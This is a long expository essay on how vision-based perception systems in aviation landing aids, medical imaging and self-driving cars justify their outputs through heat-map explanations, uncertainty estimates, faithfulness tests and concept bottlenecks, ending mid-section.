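# How perception systems justify their outputs to users and authorities: explanation and self-assessment

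## What it means for a perception system to justify an output

A perception system turns data from a sensor, such as a camera, laser scanner or CT machine, into statements about what is there. Carmakers use such systems to find pedestrians, radiologists use them to outline tumours, and aviation researchers are trying them out as landing aids. People who act on the statements, or who have to approve the systems that produce them, usually also want to know where the statements came from or how far they can rely on them.

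*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing aid that pairs a camera with a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. The camera photographs the runway during the approach, and the network outputs the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. The real-world coordinates of those corners are public, so an ordinary optimisation routine can work out the aircraft's position by searching for the position and orientation from which a camera would see the corners at those pixels. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. A follow-up paper from the same Stanford laboratory, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), warns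 that an error of more than two pixels may shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of flight.

An output is one such statement about one input. Here it is a set of positions. Other systems output a class label for a whole image ("pneumonia"), a box around an object, or a map that labels every pixel as, for example, road, pavement or tumour. Many systems combine these. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht use the example of a car's detector that takes camera and laser data and returns a box with a position, a heading, three dimensions and a label: pedestrian, bicycle or car. The landing pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) produces a box, four or more runway points and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every candidate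 runway in the picture. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, if that score clears a threshold, so the score determines which runway the aircraft steers by.

A network learns its task from labelled examples. The 2025 landing system had 10,093 training images, each labelled with the true pixel positions of the corners. For each image, a formula called the loss measures the gap between the network's output and the true positions, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After thirty passes through the images, the network's corners were on average within a pixel of the true positions on images outside the training set. No engineer specified what a corner looks like. What the network has learned is stored in its parameters, and deep networks have millions of these in up to hundreds of layers (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues,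 2019, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Anyone with access can read all the parameters, but this helps little because no single one stands for "white paint" or "edge of the tarmac", and the effect of each depends on the others. In conventional avionics, engineers specify every step, so a reviewer can trace a behaviour back to its specification. According to the 2026 landing paper, a full account of this kind is out of reach for a deep network.

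### Explanation and self-assessment

An explanation describes how the system arrived at an output, and a self-assessment, attached to the output, indicates how far one can rely on it. For the runway, an explanation might be a heat map marking the pixels on which the estimated position of, say, the far left corner depended. The self-assessment consists of the standard deviations that the 2025 network also outputs for each corner's horizontal and vertical position, typically about one pixel.

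Engineers can translate the pixel figures into terms that matter to a pilot. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) converts them into a region of space that should contain the aircraft with 95% probability. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates a bound on the position error that a fault check could miss. One kilometre from the runway, the bound along the flight path is over 400 metres when the system uses four points and roughly 32 metres when it uses twenty. A pilot can use the 400-metre figure without knowing how the network finds corners.

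A system can assess itself without giving any explanation. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew a small tethered drone through dense forest using a single forward camera, and trained a separate predictor to estimate from the camera images whether the drone's perception system was about to fail. When the predicted failure score rose above 0.5, the drone left its planned path and made short sideways or vertical movements until the score improved. The predictor uses only the images and never inspects the perception system, so "introspection" is a loose term for what it does, but its score still serves as a self-assessment.

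Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that explanation methods usually assume a system can do its task, and don't help anyone decide whether it should be given the task. They are writing about decision-making robots, but the criticism also applies to perception. For example, software can draw a heat map for any image, including a photograph of a car park given to a runway network. An earlier survey, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017), grouped explanations, confidence reports and certification as "assurances", meaning any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. The weakness of this definition is that it classifies things by their effect, so a soothing voice would count as an assurance.

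Engineers distinguish two sources of uncertainty about an output. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as when haze blurs the far end of a runway or a parked van hides half a cyclist. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for instance when a runway has markings unlike any in the training images. More training images can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not the uncertainty caused by haze. Aravantinos and Schlicht make a similar distinction between uncertainty already present in the environment and inaccuracies of the particular model.

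A network's self-assessment can miss errors on inputs unlike its training data. The network can learn to output large standard deviations for hazy images because its training set contains hazy images on which its errors were large. It can't learn this for a kind of runway missing from the training set, and Valentin and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that their network may be highly confident and badly wrong on such runways. They therefore add a geometric check. In one example, the network put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and the check flagged the error because no possible aircraft position would make the four corners appear where the network had put them.

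### Explaining an output and giving a reason to believe it

In common usage, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) follows in its survey of social science research on explanation, a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone or anything reached it. In an example from *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian. Saying "that was the lawful and safe thing to do" justifies the stop without explaining how the car turned pixels into a braking command. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) credits William Swartout's 1983 program XPLAIN as one of the first to separate justifying a decision from describing how it was reached, and warns that justifications can be used to persuade. For example, telling a doctor that a system draws on the country's best physicians may get the system adopted without helping the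 doctor understand where it fails.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes explanations, which are the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which are good reasons for it. The paper argues that the two very often diverge in work on explainable AI, partly because researchers favour methods whose pictures match human intuition. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Tests on the model are needed to determine whether a plausible explanation is also faithful, because inspecting the explanation is not enough.

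Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a network's track record gives people reason to believe its outputs. They are concerned with scientists who want to learn about nature from networks, but this part of their argument applies directly to whether the corners are where the network puts them. A faithful explanation describes the model. The justification for believing an output comes from how well the model's outputs have matched the facts across the conditions in which people checked them, and no feature of the model's internal organisation can provide it.

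This seems right, if slightly too simple. A track record applies to conditions like those of the tests, and somebody has to judge whether tonight's approach is like them. If a faithful explanation shows that the network relies on the colour of a simulator's sky, its record on simulated images is poor evidence about real ones. An explanation can therefore weaken or strengthen a reason for belief without being one itself. A self-assessment comes closer to being a reason, but it also depends on a track record. A reported standard deviation of one pixel, for example, is informative only if past errors have been about that size.

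An explanation can also cover either a single output, as a heat map does, or the whole model. As an example of the second kind, Valentin and colleagues (2026) break the internal vectors of a runway network into 512 recurring components and check how evenly each one appears across images from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite-map services. They class the more evenly spread half, which includes components for runway edges and threshold markings, as content, and the other half, which varies with the look of a particular source, as style. The network's final step places about 82% of its weight on content.

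That finding describes the model's behaviour over 47,472 test images and doesn't establish what happened on the current camera image. The score also didn't track quality, since a version of the network that started from random parameters scored 80%, statistically indistinguishable from 82%, although its median error was 3.2 pixels against 1.9. Freiesleben and König see weaknesses in explanations of both single outputs and whole models. Developers can manipulate explanations of single outputs while leaving most of the model's behaviour unchanged, and explanations of the whole model can average away bad behaviour on some kinds of input.

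### Three test cases

Suppose a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and the patient does have pneumonia, but the label depended on a mark that one hospital's portable X-ray machine prints in the corner of the image. A faithful explanation would identify the mark as the cause of the label, but would give no medical reason to accept the label. The confidence score may be high, and within that hospital this would be justified, because staff use the portable machine for the sickest patients and the mark therefore does predict pneumonia. Accuracy on the hospital's own test images would not expose the problem either. Valentin and colleagues (2026) argue that test data alone cannot readily distinguish a model with a sound mechanism from one that relies on a coincidence. The explanation is still useful, but it tells users more about the model and how it might perform at other hospitals than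 about this patient.

A heat map can faithfully show which parts of an image a network relied on even when the network's label is wrong. Suppose a car's camera picks up a cyclist, and the network outputs "pedestrian" with a heat map squarely over the cyclist. The map shows where the evidence was, but not how the network interpreted it. Many people would still find the map reassuring because it suggests that the system relies on the same parts of the scene as they do, an inference that Freiesleben and König attack. The wrong label matters because planning software that expects walking pace from a cyclist will misjudge where the cyclist is two seconds later. A low confidence score would have been more useful to the car than the map.

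The last case is a detector that attaches "90%" to every output and is right 90% of the time. Its scores are calibrated, which means that they match frequencies. The 2025 paper by Valentin and colleagues gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day, equal to the share of days on which it rains, and calls the missing quality sharpness. About 100 of every 1,000 detections will be wrong, and the scores can't be used to tell which. If the car's software discards detections scored below 80%, it keeps all the errors, and if it raises the cutoff to 95%, it has no detections left. Aravantinos and Schlicht stress that safety engineers care at runtime about whether a fault is present. A continuous uncertainty value is only a tool for finding that out, and a constant 90% is useless for this. It does give the average error rate accurately, but the manual could state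 that rate once.

### Who is asking

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability because details that make a model clear to one group may mean nothing to another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning. It asks for information with suitable detail and timing, and identifies four groups that need explanations: those who develop a system, those who certify it, those who work with it, and those who analyse afterwards what it did.

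Users have the least time. An airliner one kilometre from the runway will reach it in about fifteen seconds, so the pilot must decide immediately whether to follow the output. A radiologist may have several minutes. Neither needs to understand neural networks, but both may be better at judging the scene than the people who built the system. A picture that lets them check the output by eye can therefore be more useful to them than a description of the system's internals.

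A certifying authority has months to assess a system, with engineers and the developer's documents to draw on. Single images matter little to it because it has to judge all the flights the system will ever make, in an industry that aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. An accident investigator also has time, but is concerned with one output on one day and depends on what the system recorded at that moment. The investigator needs to know the reasons that actually produced the output, even if other good reasons could be given for it.

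Developers know the most about the system and want to find errors so they can fix them. But they also want approval, and they produce much of the evidence that the authority reads. Freiesleben and König cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's worry that misleading explanations are a particular threat when the stakes are high and those in charge of a model gain financially from its opacity.

EASA groups developers, authorities and investigators as people who want a very detailed view of the system's inner functioning, and lists support for certification among their needs. Its list for users includes help in building trust. Freiesleben and König would object to this aim as stated, because they think an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and people may decide not to. One argument to be tested is that explanations and self-assessments give an authority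 evidence for certifying a perception system. The other is that they lead users to trust the system's outputs when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong.

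## Heat maps and whether they are true to the model

Explanations of image models usually come as heat maps, which mark the pixels that an output depends on. "Depends" can mean that a small change to a pixel would change the output, that removing a region would change it, or that the network gave a region a large weight in one of its internal steps. These are different quantities, so two heat maps of the same output can differ without either being wrong.

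### Maps from gradients

A classifier computes a score for every class from the brightness values of the pixels. The simplest heat map shows the gradient of one of these scores, which is the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. For a score $S$ and an image $x$, it is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

If a network had only two input pixels and computed the score $S = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, its gradient would be (3, 0.5), and the first pixel would look six times as important as the second. For a deep network, the software runs the image through once and then uses backpropagation to work backwards from the score to the pixels. Training uses the same algorithm to find the effect of each parameter on the loss.

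Gradients are uninformative where a score has levelled off. Suppose the score is the sum of two pixel values, capped at 1, and both pixels have the value 1. Dimming either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, even though the score would be 0 if both pixels were black. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, usually an all-black image, and gradually brightening it into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in value. In the example, the gradients are 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the rest, so each pixel gets 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, is less helpful than it sounds.

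Other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each step back through the network, and its maps show the outlines of objects in fine detail.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradients at a later stage of the network instead of at the pixels. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map matters for the class, and then adds the maps up with those weights:

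$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the gradient of the score averaged over the cells of feature map $k$. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, because the map is meant to show evidence for the class and negative values probably belong to other classes. Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 would get −0.6, which ReLU changes to 0.

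On a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks the cat when the class is "cat" and the dog when the class is "dog", while Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both classes. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. For the VGG network in the paper, each map is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A distant runway would fit inside one cell. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied their maps by those of Guided Backpropagation to recover the fine detail, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

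### Maps from masking

One can also hide parts of the image and watch what happens to the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with random masks. The software divides the image into a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells and decides by a virtual coin toss which cells stay visible. It smooths the edges, shifts the whole mask by a random number of pixels, darkens the hidden parts and runs the network on what is left. After $N$ such masks, the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is

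$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

where $f(I\odot M_i)$ is the score for the image under mask $M_i$, $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if that mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the chance that a mask leaves the pixel visible. If one ignores the smoothing, this is just the average score over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

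In an invented example, a car's network scores an image for "cyclist". The image has four regions: rider, bicycle, road and sky. Six masks cover every way of keeping two regions and hiding the other two.

| Regions kept | Score for "cyclist" |
|---|---|
| Rider and bicycle | 0.9 |
| Rider and road | 0.2 |
| Rider and sky | 0.2 |
| Bicycle and road | 0.3 |
| Bicycle and sky | 0.3 |
| Road and sky | 0.1 |

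The rider is visible under three masks, with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, so the rider's importance is 1.3 / 3, or about 0.43. The bicycle gets 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, and the road and the sky get 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 each. The map is therefore warmest over the bicycle. The road and the sky get more than zero because they are credited with the scores of whatever is visible alongside them, so only the differences between regions are meaningful. The averages also don't show, as the table clearly does, that a high score requires both the rider and the bicycle, and that the score drops to 0.3 or less if either is missing.

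Real images need many more masks. A 7 × 7 grid allows about 560 trillion, and Petsiuk and colleagues sampled 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. They avoided masking single pixels because this would require even more samples and because networks can react strongly to slight changes in pixel values. Their method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so someone who has bought a system and can't look inside it could still make such a map.

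RISE needs a single score to average, which a classifier provides. A detector returns a list of boxes, and after masking a box may move, change its label or vanish. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the score with a measure of similarity. The user picks one detection to explain, and the method, D-RISE, compares it by position and class with the boxes that the detector finds in each masked image. It gives a high weight to masks that preserve the detection. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that when engineers adapt RISE or LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image, to detectors, the result mainly explains the class and can't explain why the box is where it is.

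In an example from *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), a detector drew two boxes on a scan that contained only one nodule. D-RISE produced a separate heat map for each box, so a doctor could examine the false detection on its own. The other methods in the comparison produced a single map that mixed the evidence for both boxes.

### Maps from attention weights

Many recent detectors are transformers, networks that compute attention weights as part of their normal work. In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) make heat maps from these weights in a detector for self-driving cars that combines six cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The detector cuts the sensor data into 56,400 pieces called tokens, of which 32,400 are cells of a LiDAR grid seen from above and 24,000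 are patches of camera images. It also has object queries, which are lists of numbers that can each develop into one detected object. In each of six layers, every query takes a weighted sum of the tokens' contents, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Each layer does this eight times in parallel with different weights.

To make the map, the software keeps the queries that led to confident detections and averages their weights over the six layers and eight parallel sets. It then assigns each token the largest average weight that any of these queries gave it. The software arranges the results in the layout of the original LiDAR grid and camera images to produce heat maps. It also adds up the weights by sensor to show, for example, what share of attention went to the front camera.

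Attention weights are attractive because the network itself uses them, whereas a gradient or a masking score comes from an extra calculation. But they describe only one type of step in a long computation, and a token can have a large weight even if its contents have no effect on later steps. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their maps because earlier studies had found that raw attention weights don't always reflect what influenced the output.

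### What can run in a vehicle

A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Grad-CAM also takes one forward pass but only part of a backward pass, while RISE takes thousands of forward passes. The forward pass already computes the attention weights, so an attention map needs only some averaging afterward.

Beemelmanns and colleagues put a version of their detector into a research car, where one forward pass takes 24.4 milliseconds on average on a powerful graphics card. Running 4,000 masks one after another would therefore take about 98 seconds, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover well over a kilometre. Batching the masked images would shorten this, but not nearly enough for real-time use. The team left D-RISE out of its laboratory comparison because it would have taken too long with seven sensors. They also consider Grad-CAM impractical for real-time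 use because it needs a backward pass. This objection seems weaker, since a backward pass adds far less work than thousands of forward passes, though engineers usually compile networks for vehicles to run only forward passes.

The car's dashboard screen shows the detected objects and the attention map on top of the laser scan, along with the network's current uncertainty and documents about the training data and known limitations. For simplicity, the team switched off the cameras in this version, shrank the LiDAR grid from 180 × 180 to 128 × 128 cells and trained the network further on its own recordings. The tests of the maps used the full LiDAR-camera detector on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The results are good reason to expect the dashboard maps to be similarly faithful, but nobody has shown that they are.

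Outside the car, investigators, developers and authorities can wait a few minutes for D-RISE, but they need the recorded sensor data and a copy of the network to run it.

### Comparing maps with what people expect

Some common tests of heat maps measure only whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. In one of these, the pointing game, people draw a box around the object, and a map scores a hit if its hottest point lies inside the box. The RISE method scored 87% on this test with the VGG16 network and one standard set of photographs, compared with 80% for the best competing method.

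Petsiuk and colleagues report this result but warn against reading too much into it. If a network labels a picture "car" partly because it shows a road, a faithful map should mark the road, but the pointing game would count this against the map. The test therefore favors maps that suggest the network recognizes objects as people do, when an explanation is supposed to show whether it does. Researchers have mostly tested faithfulness by damaging either the network or the image.

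### Randomising the network

A heat map that explains what a network learned should change a great deal if someone replaces the network's parameters with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, in 17 stages, starting next to the output and working back towards the image. At each stage they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity.

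When parts of the network were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same, however much of the network was random. A developer using either of the latter two methods on a picture of a bird would therefore see a sharp image of the bird even if the network could not recognise one.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Once the layers nearest the output were random, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero if the comparison included each pixel's sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class. The correlation stayed high if the signs were ignored, and the bird was still visible, so many people would look at the map and conclude that it was fine. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself (if the baseline is black),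 so its shape shows through even when the gradients are noise.

In a further experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, which removed any relation between images and labels, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation maps of handwritten digits still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stayed the same, they couldn't have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

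The researchers also ran an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the heat maps. A picture of edges tends to mark the object, and a viewer who already knows the label will easily read that picture as the reason for the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both mark that object because there is nothing else to mark. The paper uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. So Guided Backpropagation's maps do depend on the network's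 training in at least some cases. This weakens the case against the method, but I don't think it justifies trusting the maps in the original experiment, which were the same for a trained network and a random one.

Researchers have since applied these tests to object detectors (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, 2023) and to a transformer designed to be interpretable (*Disentangling Visual Transformers*, 2025). The second paper randomises the transformer's parameters, finds that the maps change, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that used the parameters to scatter random dots over the picture would pass the same test. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a map, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network's parameters.

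### Deleting what the map marks

If a map is right about which pixels matter, removing those pixels should quickly change the output. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and records the model's score after each step. A small area under the score curve means that the score fell early. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. On ResNet50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with a deletion area of 0.108 against 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.727 against 0.677. The tests somewhat favor RISE, because it also finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image.

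Beemelmanns and colleagues ran a deletion test on their LiDAR-camera detector. They removed all laser points in the marked grid cells and replaced the marked camera pixels with the image's average colour, starting with the most important regions and continuing until nothing was left. In a reverse test, they started with the least important regions. They measured detection quality with the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard metric.

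| Source of the map | Area when the most important regions go first (lower is better) | Area when the least important regions go first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer only | 11.2 | 64.6 |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 12.2 | 65.7 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 12.9 | 65.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Random order | 52.2 | 52.5 |

The detector scores 0.729 on undamaged data, so an area of about 73 would mean that masking did no harm. Removing the least-attended regions first preserves about 90% of that area, while removing the most-attended regions first preserves only about a sixth, so the attention maps clearly contain information about what the detector needs. They also did better than Grad-CAM in both tests. It is much less clear which version of attention is best, because the last layer scores better on one test and the average on the other, each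 by about a point. The team chose the average as the best compromise.

The evaluation lacks a useful comparison with a map that simply colours in the boxes the detector found. Deleting everything inside those boxes would presumably also ruin the detection score, although such a map contains no information about how the detector works. Random masking is easier to beat, since most of a street scene is empty road and buildings. The areas are also totals over all objects in many scenes, so the map for one pedestrian could be misleading even when the result is good.

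An old objection to all tests of this kind is that masked images are themselves unusual inputs. A network that has never seen a street scene full of flat grey patches may fail because of the patches rather than because it has lost the evidence it relied on. Petsiuk and colleagues concede that masking can introduce false evidence. For example, if the software restores an oval piece of a picture on a plain background, the network may well classify it as a balloon. They found that starting from a blurred image reduced this problem in the insertion test, but that blurring small regions did not work for deletion, because a good network can fill in the missing details from the surroundings. The result of a test therefore depends partly on how the tester hides parts of the image.

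Random masking partly addresses this objection. It masks the same share of the input, but the detector performed far better than it did with the most-attended regions masked, so the unfamiliarity of masked images alone can't explain the collapse in performance. However, scattered holes look different from car-shaped holes, and the shapes themselves could affect the detector. Retraining the network on masked images would make them familiar, but the test would then evaluate a different network.

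### Shortcuts that heat maps have exposed

Despite these problems, heat maps have uncovered real faults. In one example from the paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, a network found a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the heat map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. The researchers suspected that the training data had contained few black sheep, which a developer can check and fix.

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people watching it. The researchers studied a classifier, of an older type than deep networks, that recognised horses in a widely used collection of photographs. Its heat maps highlighted a corner of the picture where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source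 tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car.

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Training sets often took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources predicted the diagnosis. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Heat maps marked parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that label the left or right side of the body.

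In the horse case, the heat map suggested to the researchers that the classifier relied on the caption, and the edited pictures proved it. Without the edits, a sceptic could have said that the map was an artefact. It also helped that a caption is so obviously the wrong cue for a horse. The heat map would have helped much less if the classifier had relied on the type of grass in the paddock, because highlighted grass around a horse's legs would look like slight imprecision in marking the horse.

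A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a picture "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM map highlights the cat, but doesn't show why the network chose that kind of cat. On an X-ray, a warm patch over the lung could mean that the network responded to signs of infection or to the contrast setting of one hospital's machine, which also affects the lung area. If a cue is spread over the whole image, the map may show no suspicious spot. So an odd heat map is a good reason to investigate a system, but a sensible-looking one is weak evidence that the system is sound.

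### What a map can establish

When two methods disagree about the same output, there is usually no correct map to check them against. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that the correct maps are unknown in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every method relies on assumptions, because each requires a choice about what counts as a missing feature or which baseline to compare with. It proposes that people who publish a heat map state these choices alongside it. For instance, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives a pixel that is already black a value of zero, however much the network relies on it. The map could therefore fail to show that the network relied on a black tyre or a dark runway.

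When two attribution methods produce similar heat maps, the agreement isn't always independent evidence that the maps are true to the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods which satisfy the usual mathematical requirements tend to produce similar results, so the agreement may only reflect the requirements the methods share.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the strongest negative result. The proof covers methods that are complete, like Integrated Gradients, and also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP, a popular method that uses game theory to divide a score among features, has both properties. The theorem concerns the use of these values to infer how the model would respond if a feature,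 such as a watermark, changed.

Completeness requires a heat map's values to add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for the baseline. Those values don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness 0.5, and the baseline is black. Models A and B both give a score of 0.2 for black and 0.8 for the current brightness, so the pixel gets a value of 0.6 in both. If the pixel gets slightly brighter, model A's score rises, but model B's score falls because it peaks just below 0.5.

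Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any image, for any feature, if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. They can fix the model's behaviour near the image however they like, and then bend it further away so that the feature gets any value they choose. As a result, every test based only on these values satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

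Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that reacts to the watermark, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each measured on the model for which the test does worst. If a test is guaranteed to have a 90% chance of flagging any model that reacts, its guaranteed chance of clearing one that doesn't is at most 10%, which is no better than flagging models at random 90% of the time.

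To test whether the problem extends beyond the unusual networks used in the proof, the researchers trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images. They then tried to predict from heat-map values how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, as were those based on plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, three methods the theorem doesn't cover. Single pixels are a harsh test, since people usually care about regions, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

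The theorem has limits. Plain gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change to a pixel. The proof doesn't cover Grad-CAM, RISE or attention maps, which are not complete and linear, but it doesn't show that they are reliable either. The theorem rules out conclusions drawn from the values alone. A heat map can still suggest where to look, which is all the horse researchers needed.

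Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a different problem, which occurs when features carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may then rely on different features, so a feature ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the developer retrains it. The three are independent researchers who worked mostly with tabular data, and it is unclear how far their figures apply to images. But neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a map made for last year's version of a network may be a poor guide to this year's. People can also deliberately create misleading explanations.

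Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people who need a dependable answer decide exactly what they want to know and then test it by running the model repeatedly. To learn whether a network reacts to a watermark, one can vary the watermark and watch the output. In their example, which assumes that the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether ten pixels matter, with no false alarms. This would take about eight minutes at the speed of the detector in the research car. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the approach works only for someone who already has a specific suspicion.

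## Explanations in concepts and words

A heat map over a cyclist doesn't show whether the network responded to the wheels, the helmet or the shadow on the road. People would usually explain this by naming things. Engineers have tried several ways to produce such explanations for perception systems, and these differ mainly in whether the system's output has to depend on the concepts or words that people can read.

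### A readable step in the middle

One way to make a system's output explainable is to split the task into two steps, with an intermediate result that people can read. *Clinically Applicable Deep Learning for Diagnosis and Referral in Retinal Disease* (2018), by Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues from Google's DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, describes such a system for optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to produce cross-sectional images of the retina. A first network labels every point of the scan with a type of tissue or a sign of disease, such as fluid under the retina. A second network receives only this map and outputs diagnoses and a referral: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation. According to *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, an editorial in the journal *EBioMedicine*, the system reportedly handles more than 50 eye conditions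 and performs at least as well as clinical experts.

An eye doctor can compare the tissue map with the scan to check whether the fluid is where the network marked it. A heat map can't be checked this way, because the scan doesn't show which pixels a network relied on. The tissue map is also faithful in a limited but useful way. The second network makes its diagnosis without access to the scan, so if the map shows no fluid, the diagnosis can't have depended on detecting any.

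The split also helps engineers locate faults. When De Fauw and colleagues tried the system on scans from a different make of scanner, nearly half of the referrals were wrong. They retrained only the first network, and the error rate fell to about 3%, so the problem was in reading the scans, not in diagnosing from the maps. However, both halves are still deep networks, so the first may mark fluid for a bad reason, and the map doesn't show how the second weighed the features on it. Experts also had to label the tissue in hundreds of scans by hand.

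### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

A concept bottleneck model uses a short list of named properties instead of a map. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues made the design popular in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions, one after the other:

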